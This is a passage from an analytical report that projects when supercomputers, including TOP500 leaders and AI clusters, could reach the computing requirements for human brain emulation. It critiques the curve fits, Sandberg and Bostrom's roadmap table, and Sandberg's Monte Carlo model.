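| Levelling double exponential, 1993–2026, twelve machines | about 2063 | never | about 22 |

The single exponential for 1993–2026 is the least-squares line through the twelve November machines used earlier to compare fits. Each of the other two passes through the first and last machines of its period.

**Single exponential, 1993–2013.** This curve does not account for the slowdown and was already 85 times too high in June 2026. Even if the old growth rate returned at once, performance would rise from LineShine's level and reach 10^22 in early 2039, almost seven years after the date in the table.

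Charts of brain emulation still use single exponentials. In *Estimations of Human Brain Emulation Required Performance*, Tga.D plotted the fastest supercomputers against the requirements for each level of detail and added a trend line that doubles every 1.1 years. A line with that doubling time starting at the CM-5 reaches 10^22 in 2034 and 10^25 in 2045.

The single exponential fitted to 1993–2026 averages the fast growth before 2013 with the slower growth since. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* used a similar trend from the TOP500's own chart to estimate that the biggest machine of late 2025 should have had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s. The line through the twelve machines gives a measured speed of 5.5 exaflop/s for that date, which is consistent with a peak of 8.

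The 2039 and 2052 dates are probably too early, because LineShine is already well below this line. A line through only the CM-5 and LineShine has nearly the same slope but gives mid-2042 and mid-2055. These dates are about three years later almost entirely because the projection starts from LineShine's actual speed.

**Single exponential, 2013–2026.** This curve assumes that the top machine's performance will keep growing tenfold every 7.2 years. It starts from LineShine, so performance doesn't first have to catch up with the curve, but its slope depends on two machines, Tianhe-2 and LineShine. Starting at Titan instead of Tianhe-2 gives 2050 for 10^22 and 2069 for 10^25. The later of the two lines fitted to the twelve machines gives 2049 and 2068, and ending the period in November 2026 instead of June gives 2053 and 2076. These choices change the date for 10^22 fairly little, but they move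 the date for 10^25 by up to eight years.

Electricity use provides a separate check on the dates from all three single exponentials. Tom's Hardware gives LineShine's power draw as 42.22 megawatts, and at that efficiency a machine of 10^22 FLOP/s would need about 190 gigawatts. If speed per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.29 a year, as it did between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, the machine would draw about 42 gigawatts in mid-2032, about 6 gigawatts in late 2039 and about 240 megawatts in late 2052. The 2032 date is out of reach without a sudden leap in efficiency, because the machine would draw a thousand times as much power as LineShine. In 2052 it would need only six times LineShine's power, although efficiency would have to improve 800-fold by then.

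The **accelerating double exponential for 1976–2013** has already failed. It reaches 10^22 FLOP/s in late 2024, but two years later the fastest listed machine is still about 4,500 times slower than that. It also reaches 10^18 FLOP/s in late 2016, more than five years before Frontier did.

The fit mixed the Cray-1's peak speed with two Linpack speeds, but that doesn't explain its failure. Using peak speeds for all three machines moves the date for 10^22 by only a year, to late 2025, which has also passed. A different accelerating curve could still fit future machines if growth sped up again, but the record since 2013 shows no sign of that.

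**Levelling double exponential, 1993–2026.** The three-machine curve has a ceiling of about one-seventeenth of 10^22, and the ceiling is still below 10^22 if Titan replaces Tianhe-2 in the fit. The best fit to all twelve machines has a much higher ceiling and passes 10^22 around 2063, but never reaches 10^25.

The "never" in the table therefore depends on a ceiling that the data barely determine. The equation contains no information about heat, materials or money, so evidence for a real ceiling has to come from engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study in which Erik DeBenedictis found that heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers and expected existing technology to reach a limit between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Going further would take better cooling or components that waste less energy. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss several candidates, including reversible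 logic, which avoids erasing information and so can in principle give off less heat. The best implementations in 2008 still used a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy.

### How much an error in the threshold matters

On a single exponential, making the threshold ten times higher delays the date by exactly one decade time. Sandberg and Bostrom used this to defend their rough estimates, arguing that exact numbers are unnecessary because an extra power of ten adds only about five years.

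That is a fair defence of an estimate for one level of detail. Their factors for the electrophysiology level, for example, imply 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s, depending on how one reads the time step. This tenfold difference moves the date by 3.5 years at the growth rate of 1993–2013 and by 7.2 years at the rate since. The defence is weaker when nobody knows which level is right. Estimates across the levels range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a gap that takes 24 years to cross at the earlier rate and 50 at the later one.

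The same rule applies to any other factor that separates a machine's Linpack speed from the speed an emulation needs. The largest brain simulations so far ran at between 1/60 and 1/90 of their machine's Linpack speed. If an emulation ran no more efficiently, and its requirement were stated as the speed the program actually achieves, every date would be six or seven years later at the old growth rate and 13 or 14 years later at the recent one.

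Sandberg and Bostrom also applied the rule to animals. A macaque brain has about 14% as many synapses as a human one, and a mouse brain about 0.1%. If the computing needed scales with the number of synapses, supercomputers could emulate a macaque brain 3.2 years before a human one and a mouse brain 11 years before. At the rate the top machine has improved since 2013, those intervals would be about 6 and 21 years, so the first mouse emulation would give more warning of the first human one if hardware progress slowed.

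An error in the growth rate, by contrast, accumulates with every tenfold increase still to come. LineShine is 3.66 tenfold increases short of 10^22 and 6.66 short of 10^25. If the true doubling time is one month longer than the estimate, each tenfold increase takes 0.28 years longer, and the two dates move later by 1.0 and 1.8 years. The old and recent doubling times differ by far more than a month, so projections from LineShine's speed using the two rates differ by more than 13 years at 10^22 and about 25 at 10^25.

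On a double exponential, how much an error in the threshold shifts the predicted date depends on where the threshold lies. The accelerating curve takes less than five years to get from 10^22 to 10^25, so if it is right, the level of detail an emulation needs makes little difference to the date. The threshold matters much more on the levelling curve through twelve machines, which reaches 10^21 around 2049, 10^22 around 2063 and 10^23 around 2085. Each further power of ten takes longer, and those above the curve's ceiling are never reached.

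The scatter of individual machines matters much less. The twelve machines typically differ from the two-line fit by about a third, which is less than a year of growth at recent rates.

### The price label in Sandberg and Bostrom's table

The 2008 roadmap has its own table of dates, with two columns for processing, one extrapolating commodity (off-the-shelf) computers and the other supercomputers. Both column headings give a budget of $1 million, but the dates in the supercomputer column all match a budget of $100 million, the same mismatch already seen in the date for 10^18 FLOP/s.

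The supercomputer dates come from a formula in the roadmap's appendix for millions of FLOP/s per dollar:

[MFLOPS/$] = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7).

The figure of 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar is Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflop/s divided by its price of roughly $100 million. Buying 10^18 FLOP/s for $100 million requires 10,000 MFLOPS per dollar, which is 2.99 tenfold increases above 10.26. At 3.7 years per tenfold increase, that takes 11.1 years and gives 2019, the year in the table. Buying it for $1 million requires a million MFLOPS per dollar, which takes 4.99 tenfold increases, or 18.5 years, and gives 2026.

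| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Commodity column, as printed | Supercomputer column, as printed | Formula with $100 million | Formula with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2044 | 2052 |

The calculated years are rounded down, as the printed ones seem to be. The printed years also match a $100 million budget at the higher levels, up to 10^43 FLOP/s in 2111. The stated price is 100 times lower, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by a factor of 100 and makes every date 7.4 years later.

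The entry for 10^15 FLOP/s also supports this reading. The table dates it to 2008, and a footnote names Roadrunner, which cost a hundred times the budget in the heading. (The footnote credits Roadrunner with 1.7 petaflop/s, but the appendix uses the 1.026 that the TOP500 lists.)

A note under the table makes the mistake worse by telling readers to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a "Manhattan project" with a budget of $1 billion. That would be right if the dates were based on $1 million, since a budget a thousand times larger brings them forward by three decade times of 3.7 years each. Subtracting 11.1 years from the printed dates puts a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, when $1 billion would have bought about 10^16 FLOP/s at Roadrunner's price. The correct subtraction is 3.7 years, which gives 2015 for 10^18 FLOP/s and 2030 for 10^22 FLOP/s.

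The commodity column does match its heading. Its formula is

[MFLOPS/$] = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/D),

where D is 5.6 years, the decade time that Sandberg and Bostrom found for instructions per second per dollar. The 0.88 reflects their finding that FLOP/s grew slightly more slowly than instructions per second. Together they make a tenfold improvement take 6.4 years. For 10^22 FLOP/s on $1 million, the formula gives 2068, as printed, and its adjustment of 19.1 years for a $1 billion project is also correct.

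At 10^22, the printed dates in the two columns are 35 years apart, but with equal budgets the gap would be 27 years. The gap is still large because computing per dollar is assumed to improve tenfold every 3.7 years in one column and every 6.4 years in the other.

The commodity dates are also uncertain, because Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for D. In their formula, that range puts the date for 10^22 anywhere from 2045 to 2102. They concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models are enough. Their supercomputer column supports this conclusion even at the stated price, but the central date in their commodity column does not.

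Later supercomputer prices fit the slower commodity formula better. Carlsmith, summarising his findings in Coefficient Giving's *new report on how much computational power it takes*, puts Fugaku at about $1 billion for 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 400 MFLOPS per dollar. For 2020, the year Fugaku entered the list, the supercomputer formula gives about 18,000 MFLOPS per dollar, which is 45 times too high. The commodity formula gives about 260, much closer to the real figure. The price of a national flagship project may include much besides hardware, but that alone can't explain so large an error.

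Graphics processors did much better. According to the same summary, Nvidia's V100 reaches up to 10^14 FLOP/s and costs about $10,000, which is 10,000 MFLOPS per dollar. That is a peak speed in reduced-precision arithmetic, so it is only loosely comparable with Linpack results. Still, by 2020 ten V100s offered a nominal 10^15 FLOP/s for $100,000, while the commodity column's projected price for that speed was $1 million in 2023.

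Sandberg and Bostrom give separate dates for memory, which are easy to confuse with the processing dates. They expected $1 million to buy enough memory for both a spiking network and an electrophysiology model in 2019, and for a metabolome model in 2029. The spiking network's memory date is the same as its date in the supercomputer column. The metabolome model's memory date is fifteen years earlier than the corresponding processing date, because they expected processing to be the harder requirement.

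The last machine on the TOP500 list, used as a guide to the computing power a research project could get, has improved even more slowly. At its growth rate since 2013, it would reach 10^22 FLOP/s around 2086, and at its rate since 2020, not until the 2140s.

### Sandberg's simulation of many futures

A table of dates shows how much the choice of curve matters, but it gives no probabilities. Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate them in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* by generating 100,000 scenarios of how human brain emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws its uncertain inputs at random and calculates a result, so the spread of results reflects the uncertainty in the inputs.

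For each scenario, the program randomly draws a level of detail around the electrophysiology level, which sets the computing requirement. It then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every power of ten equally likely, and a curve for the growth of computing per dollar. Hardware is ready when computing per dollar times the budget meets the requirement.

Brain emulation requires fast enough hardware, a detailed enough scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, so it arrives only when the last of these is ready. Sandberg assumed that serious research on scanning would begin within 30 years and that scanning would then take about ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten. He gave the time for neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years.

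For computing growth, Sandberg used Koh and Magee's series for MIPS per dollar. For each scenario, the program draws as many machines from the data as the full set contains, allowing repeats, and fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of their performance. Each draw contains a slightly different set of machines, so the curves differ. This method is the ordinary bootstrap, though he relates it to the jackknife.

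The S-curve is closely related to the double exponentials in the table of dates. Long before its midpoint it is nearly an accelerating double exponential, and long after the midpoint it is nearly a levelling one. Unlike a double exponential, it can therefore follow growth that speeds up and later slows down. However, it needs a fourth parameter, and its ceiling is very hard to estimate from data that stop before the slowdown.

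The fitted curves give widely different predictions for 2100. The median is 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar, and the 90% range runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46, a span of 37 powers of ten. The top of that range is physically absurd. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing each bit in a single atom could perform at most 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. To reach the top of the range, one dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of such a computer.

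Sandberg ran the model with two data sets and also replaced the S-curve with a plain exponential. The dates in the table cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives.

| Computing growth | Hardware never good enough | A quarter arrive by | Half by | Three quarters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
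| Plain exponential | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

In the main version, emulation arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of scenarios. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. So even if a curve correctly predicts when hardware will be sufficient, that date is often too early for emulation.

The median dates for the two S-curves leave out scenarios that never produce an emulation. The median is 2059 with Nordhaus's data and 2064 in the main version, but hardware never suffices in about half of the Nordhaus scenarios. As a result, only about 25% of all Nordhaus scenarios have produced an emulation by 2059, compared with 40% of all scenarios in the main version by 2064. The Nordhaus median is earlier partly because many of its slow scenarios count as "never" and are excluded.

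The plain exponential gives the latest dates, even though it has no ceiling and eventually reaches any threshold. Sandberg explains that an exponential fitted to the whole history follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000, which the S-curve picks up. This makes the median date 51 years later. He adds that double exponential and hyperbolic curves give roughly the same result as a faster exponential. With those curves, hardware would be ready earlier, and scanning and neuroscience would more often determine the date.

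One of the paper's numbers has a unit problem. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, roughly what a model that tracks individual proteins would need. That is 10^33 instructions per second, but the 2008 roadmap gives 10^26 FLOP/s for such a model. If only the label is wrong, the dates are unaffected. If the program compared FLOP/s directly with MIPS, it made the hardware requirement about a million times too high and the hardware dates too late.

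### What averaging over curves adds

Sandberg's method varies the threshold, the budget and the growth rate at once, whereas a single crossing date assumes all three are known. A scenario can therefore combine a low threshold with slow growth, or a high threshold with a large budget. The method also gives a probability that the threshold is never reached, which an average of crossing dates can't do.

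The result depends on what the analyst averages. The three fits to the twelve machines give a mean speed of about 730 exaflop/s for November 2036, but a median of only 110 exaflop/s. Almost all of the mean comes from the straight line, which fits the recent machines worst. Sandberg avoided this problem by finding the date in each scenario first and then reporting percentiles of the dates.

His percentiles come from resampling the data, which shows how much the parameters of one type of curve could vary, but they don't cover the choice between types. In the main version, half of the successful scenarios fall between 2053 and 2080. Switching to a plain exponential moves the median to 2115.

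Combining several types of curve would require weights, and equal weights would be a poor choice. Weighting the six curves in the table for No. 1 equally would imply a one-in-six chance that a listed machine reached 10^22 FLOP/s in 2024, although none did. A sensible average would test each curve on data not used to fit it and give less weight to those that failed. The accelerating curve would then get almost no weight, and the exponential for 1993–2013 very little.

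Resampling one machine at a time also ignores the correlation between machines from the same period. This probably makes the fitted curves too similar over the recorded years, even though they differ hugely in 2100.

Sandberg acknowledged most of the model's limits. He wrote that it mainly combines his own guesses about the inputs, and that uncertainty about Moore's Law should grow for dates further ahead. The simulation ignores the price of electricity, even though some of its scenarios need more power than the world generated in 2010. It also requires emulation to run in real time, and it assumes that emulation is possible, because he saw no way to estimate the probability that it is.

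He also recommended updating the model with newer processors. Koh and Magee's series stops before the recent slowdowns. With later years included, the S-curves would probably level off sooner, and the hardware would never become good enough in more of the scenarios.

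## Would another measure of the largest computers give another answer?

All the dates above for the fastest machine depend on one benchmark, Linpack, and on owners choosing to submit results. Some of the largest computers never appear on the list. For those that do, other benchmarks can give speeds several times higher than Linpack's or a hundred times lower.

### Missing machines

The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois among the operators that don't submit results, even if they run Linpack when testing a new machine. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, point out that companies avoid submitting because a Linpack run takes machines and engineers away from more profitable work, and because they would rather not tell competitors how many large systems they have.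 Microsoft did submit a result for Eagle, which ranks No. 7.

China once had more machines on the TOP500 list than any other country, with 227 in late 2019, according to CDRinfo. In November 2026 it had 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Pilz and colleagues write that Chinese owners stopped reporting in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions, while TechSpot (2026) dates their absence from 2023. insideHPC's *TOP500: El Cap Stays on Top, Jupiter Joins Exascale Club* (2025) says China is known to have several unlisted machines of roughly an exaflop/s.

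By reducing turnover, the loss of Chinese entries may also have contributed to the second slowdown at No. 500, after 2020.

LineShine shows that a machine missing from the list can appear abruptly. It debuted in June 2026 because its owners chose to disclose it then, and they could have done so earlier or not at all. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result was better evidence of China's wish to show that it can make its own chips than of its position in AI. LineShine's debut has not led to full reporting of Chinese systems. TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system appeared in November, although ServerNews describes one newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators.

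The No. 1 series is therefore a lower bound on the speed of the fastest computer. Omitting the Chinese machines probably causes a modest error, since even an unlisted machine twice as fast as LineShine would bring a crossing date forward by only 2.2 years at the growth rate since 2013. Commercial AI clusters are a much larger omission.

### Counting AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues built a separate record of these clusters. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They then used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They also added machines from the TOP500 and other collections. They included a system only if it was on one campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system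 of its time.

The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to 2025, plus 225 older ones. It covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies by company, with 43% for Meta and none for Apple, but about half of the 25 largest known training runs were matched to a system in the dataset.

The growth rates come from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Speed here is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's advertised peak in 16-bit arithmetic, so it resembles Rpeak more than Rmax. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), and power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year.

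The choice of study period matters too. Summit, the American machine that led in January 2019, began operating before the period starts, so the regression leaves it out. From Summit to xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, the top speed rose 57-fold, or by a factor of only 1.9 a year. Pilz and colleagues found several other machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and could not tell whether this was real or due to gaps in their data.

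The table compares their results with the TOP500 over a similar period, using the November lists of 2020 and 2025.

| Series | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Summit to Colossus, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 1.06 |
| TOP500 No. 1 | 2020–2025 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| TOP500 sum | 2020–2025 | 1.44 | 1.9 |
| TOP500 No. 500 | 2020–2025 | 1.14 | 5.2 |

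Starting in 2020 lowers the growth rate for No. 1, because Fugaku was new then and unusually far ahead. Starting from Sunway TaihuLight in November 2017 raises the rate to 1.45, still far below 2.5. Pilz and colleagues also use 1.45 for the TOP500, but for all of 1994–2023, because they rely on a doubling time from Benhari and colleagues that is too long.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, now follows the largest sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It reports that, by this measure, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

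Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was second in computing capacity, with 1.019 million H100-equivalents. These numbers change quickly. Earlier the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second by power, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

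The new data allow a short out-of-sample test. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. At the end of May, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site had 760,000, about 50% more. By November, Colossus 2 had passed the one million they forecast for June 2027. Their forecast was too low, whereas most long-range forecasts for the TOP500 No. 1 were far too high.

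However, a site isn't necessarily one computer. Epoch AI groups buildings up to about ten kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them, and several users may share a site. LineShine's Linpack score, by contrast, comes from running a single problem across the machine.

### Why 16-bit and 64-bit speeds need separate lines

A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, while a standard 16-bit number carries about three. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a chip can fit far more 16-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones in the same area. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster. A 16-bit operation therefore uses fewer resources than a 64-bit one, but is less precise.

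The ratio of low-precision speed to 64-bit speed varies between machines, because designers divide the chip area differently. Eagle and Fugaku have similar Linpack speeds, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaflop/s, but in 8-bit arithmetic Eagle can reach 29 exaflop/s and Fugaku 4.3, according to Pilz and colleagues. Lux, a new American machine, is rated at 0.317 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 in 8-bit and 40 in 4-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

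Switching measures partway through a series creates false growth. Pilz and colleagues list Frontier at 14.4 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 13 times its first Linpack score. A data set that switched from Linpack speeds to 16-bit speeds at Frontier would contain a jump equal to eight years of growth at the rate since 2013. Part of the jump would arise because the 16-bit figure is a theoretical peak, while Linpack speeds are measured.

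In the HPL-MxP benchmark, a computer solves a dense system of equations, as in Linpack, but does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on this benchmark, 3.6 times its Linpack speed, and placed fourth. El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflop/s because its accelerators have fast low-precision circuits, which LineShine's processors lack. A curve fitted to HPL-MxP results would therefore have El Capitan rather than LineShine as the fastest computer in 2026.

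### Colossus 2 in 16-bit operations

Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 can be converted into FLOP/s. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, one H100-equivalent stands for 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 runs at half that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If the same is true of the chips in Colossus 2, then

1.475 × 10^6 × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 16-bit FLOP/s.

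This is about 1.5 million times Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain and 1,500 times the requirement Sandberg and Bostrom print for a spiking network. For electrophysiology, they print a requirement of 10^22 FLOP/s, about seven times this figure, but one reading of their factors implies 10^21, which this figure exceeds. Their metabolome model needs several thousand times this figure.

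Sixteen-bit arithmetic may well be precise enough for matching the brain's abilities, since companies already train AI models in 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit arithmetic. It might be too imprecise for emulating a brain, because an emulation adds up many tiny changes and rounding can erase them.

Suppose a simulated neuron is at −75 millivolts and should drift back to −65 with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. In each 0.1-millisecond step, it should cover 1/200 of the remaining distance. Standard 16-bit numbers in this range are 0.0625 millivolts apart, so the computer rounds any change below about 0.031 millivolts to zero. Once the voltage is within 6.25 millivolts of its target, every change is smaller than that, so the voltage stops moving.

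Programmers can avoid this failure by storing the voltage in 32 bits, or by storing only its distance from the resting value. These fixes slow the computation somewhat, and nobody has shown that a whole brain model would stay accurate with them. The 16-bit figure is best read as an upper limit on useful speed for an electrophysiology model.

We can also convert in the other direction and estimate a Linpack score for Colossus 2. Eagle's Linpack speed is about 1/52 of its 8-bit peak. The same ratio would give Colossus 2 about 56 exaflop/s, 26 times LineShine's speed and nearly three times the combined speed of the entire November 2026 list. The true score would probably be lower, because recent AI chips have improved more in low-precision speed than in 64-bit speed, and because the site may not work as one machine.

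If the 56 exaflop/s were real, though, the top speed would have doubled every 1.26 years since Tianhe-2, rather than every 2.16 years as on the official list. Before Tianhe-2, it doubled every 1.05 years. Much of the slowdown at No. 1 may therefore be due to machines missing from the list. Some slowdown would remain, because 56 exaflop/s is only about a quarter of what the pre-2013 trend implies for late 2026.

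### The opposite correction

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) measures how well a computer handles heavy memory traffic, of which Linpack generates relatively little. Like Linpack, it solves a system of equations, but a sparse one, in which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. The processors do little arithmetic on each number, so memory speed limits performance. The Linpack and HPCG scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

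| Machine | Linpack (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG ÷ Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 7,920 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 16,700 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 11,400 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 11,600 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3,300 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

LineShine scores 22 petaflop/s on HPCG, close to the 24.44 petaflop/s that CerebroSim, the human-scale brain simulation, sustained on most of the same machine. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s on Fugaku, which scores 16.0 petaflop/s on HPCG. In both cases the HPCG score was within about a factor of two of the simulation's speed, far closer than the Linpack score, though two simulations are a small sample.

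By this measure, LineShine is above Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s but 45 times too slow for 10^18. At the growth rate of No. 1 since 2013, closing that gap would take another 12 years. HPCG speeds may be growing more slowly. LineShine entered the list six years after Fugaku and is five times as fast on Linpack, but only 38% faster on HPCG. Fugaku has exceptionally fast memory for its Linpack speed, so comparing the two probably understates the general rate of progress.

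AI clusters lose even more speed on this kind of work. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine built with Nvidia's AI chips, is about 880 times slower on HPCG than in mixed precision. If Colossus 2 slowed by the same factor from its 16-bit peak, it would run at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just above the spiking-network threshold instead of 1,500 times above it. This estimate is very rough, partly because HPCG uses 64-bit numbers, and a program that used shorter numbers would move less data to and from memory.

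### Better hardware or bigger bills

Power accounts for nearly all the difference in growth between AI supercomputers and the TOP500 leaders. Power use grew by a factor of 2.0 a year for AI supercomputers and 1.07 for the TOP500 leaders. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, performance per watt on Linpack grew almost as fast, by 1.29 a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in AI supercomputer performance came from using more power and 30% from higher performance per watt.

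Splitting the growth by money gives the same result. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3. Pilz and colleagues also split the growth into the number of chips and the speed of each chip, and both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. This second split overstates the contribution of better hardware, because part of the extra speed per chip came from using chips that cost more and drew more power.

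Efficiency improvements eventually meet physical limits, but until then they make a machine faster without raising its electricity bill. Growth that comes from spending requires spending more every year. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose by 84% in 2025, to $413 billion, according to Quartz (2026). At that rate, it would reach about $180 trillion a year in 2035, more than the world economy now produces annually.

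Electricity may become a constraint sooner. Pilz and colleagues extend their trends to June 2030 and get a leading system with 2 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They consider the chips and the money feasible but doubt that one site could get that much power. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with about 2.3 gigawatts. That is close to the Pilz trend for that year but only about a quarter of the power projected for 2030.

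The next table starts from Colossus 2 in November 2026. As long as power doubles every year, performance grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Once power stops growing, performance grows only through efficiency, by a factor of 1.34 a year.

| Power at the largest site | Reaches 10^22 (16-bit) | Reaches 10^25 (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | about 2029 | about 2036 |
| Doubles every year up to 9 gigawatts | about 2029 | about 2051 |
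| Stays at the level of Colossus 2 | about 2033 | about 2057 |

All three dates for 10^22 are decades earlier than 2052, the date we get by extending the No. 1 series at its growth rate since 2013. However, the three earlier dates are based on theoretical 16-bit operations. For 10^25, the limit on power moves the date by 15 to 21 years.

Companies may respond by splitting a training run among several sites, which Pilz and colleagues say has already happened. This would help brain emulation less, because a real-time spiking network has to exchange signals about every millisecond, and light in an optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres in that time.
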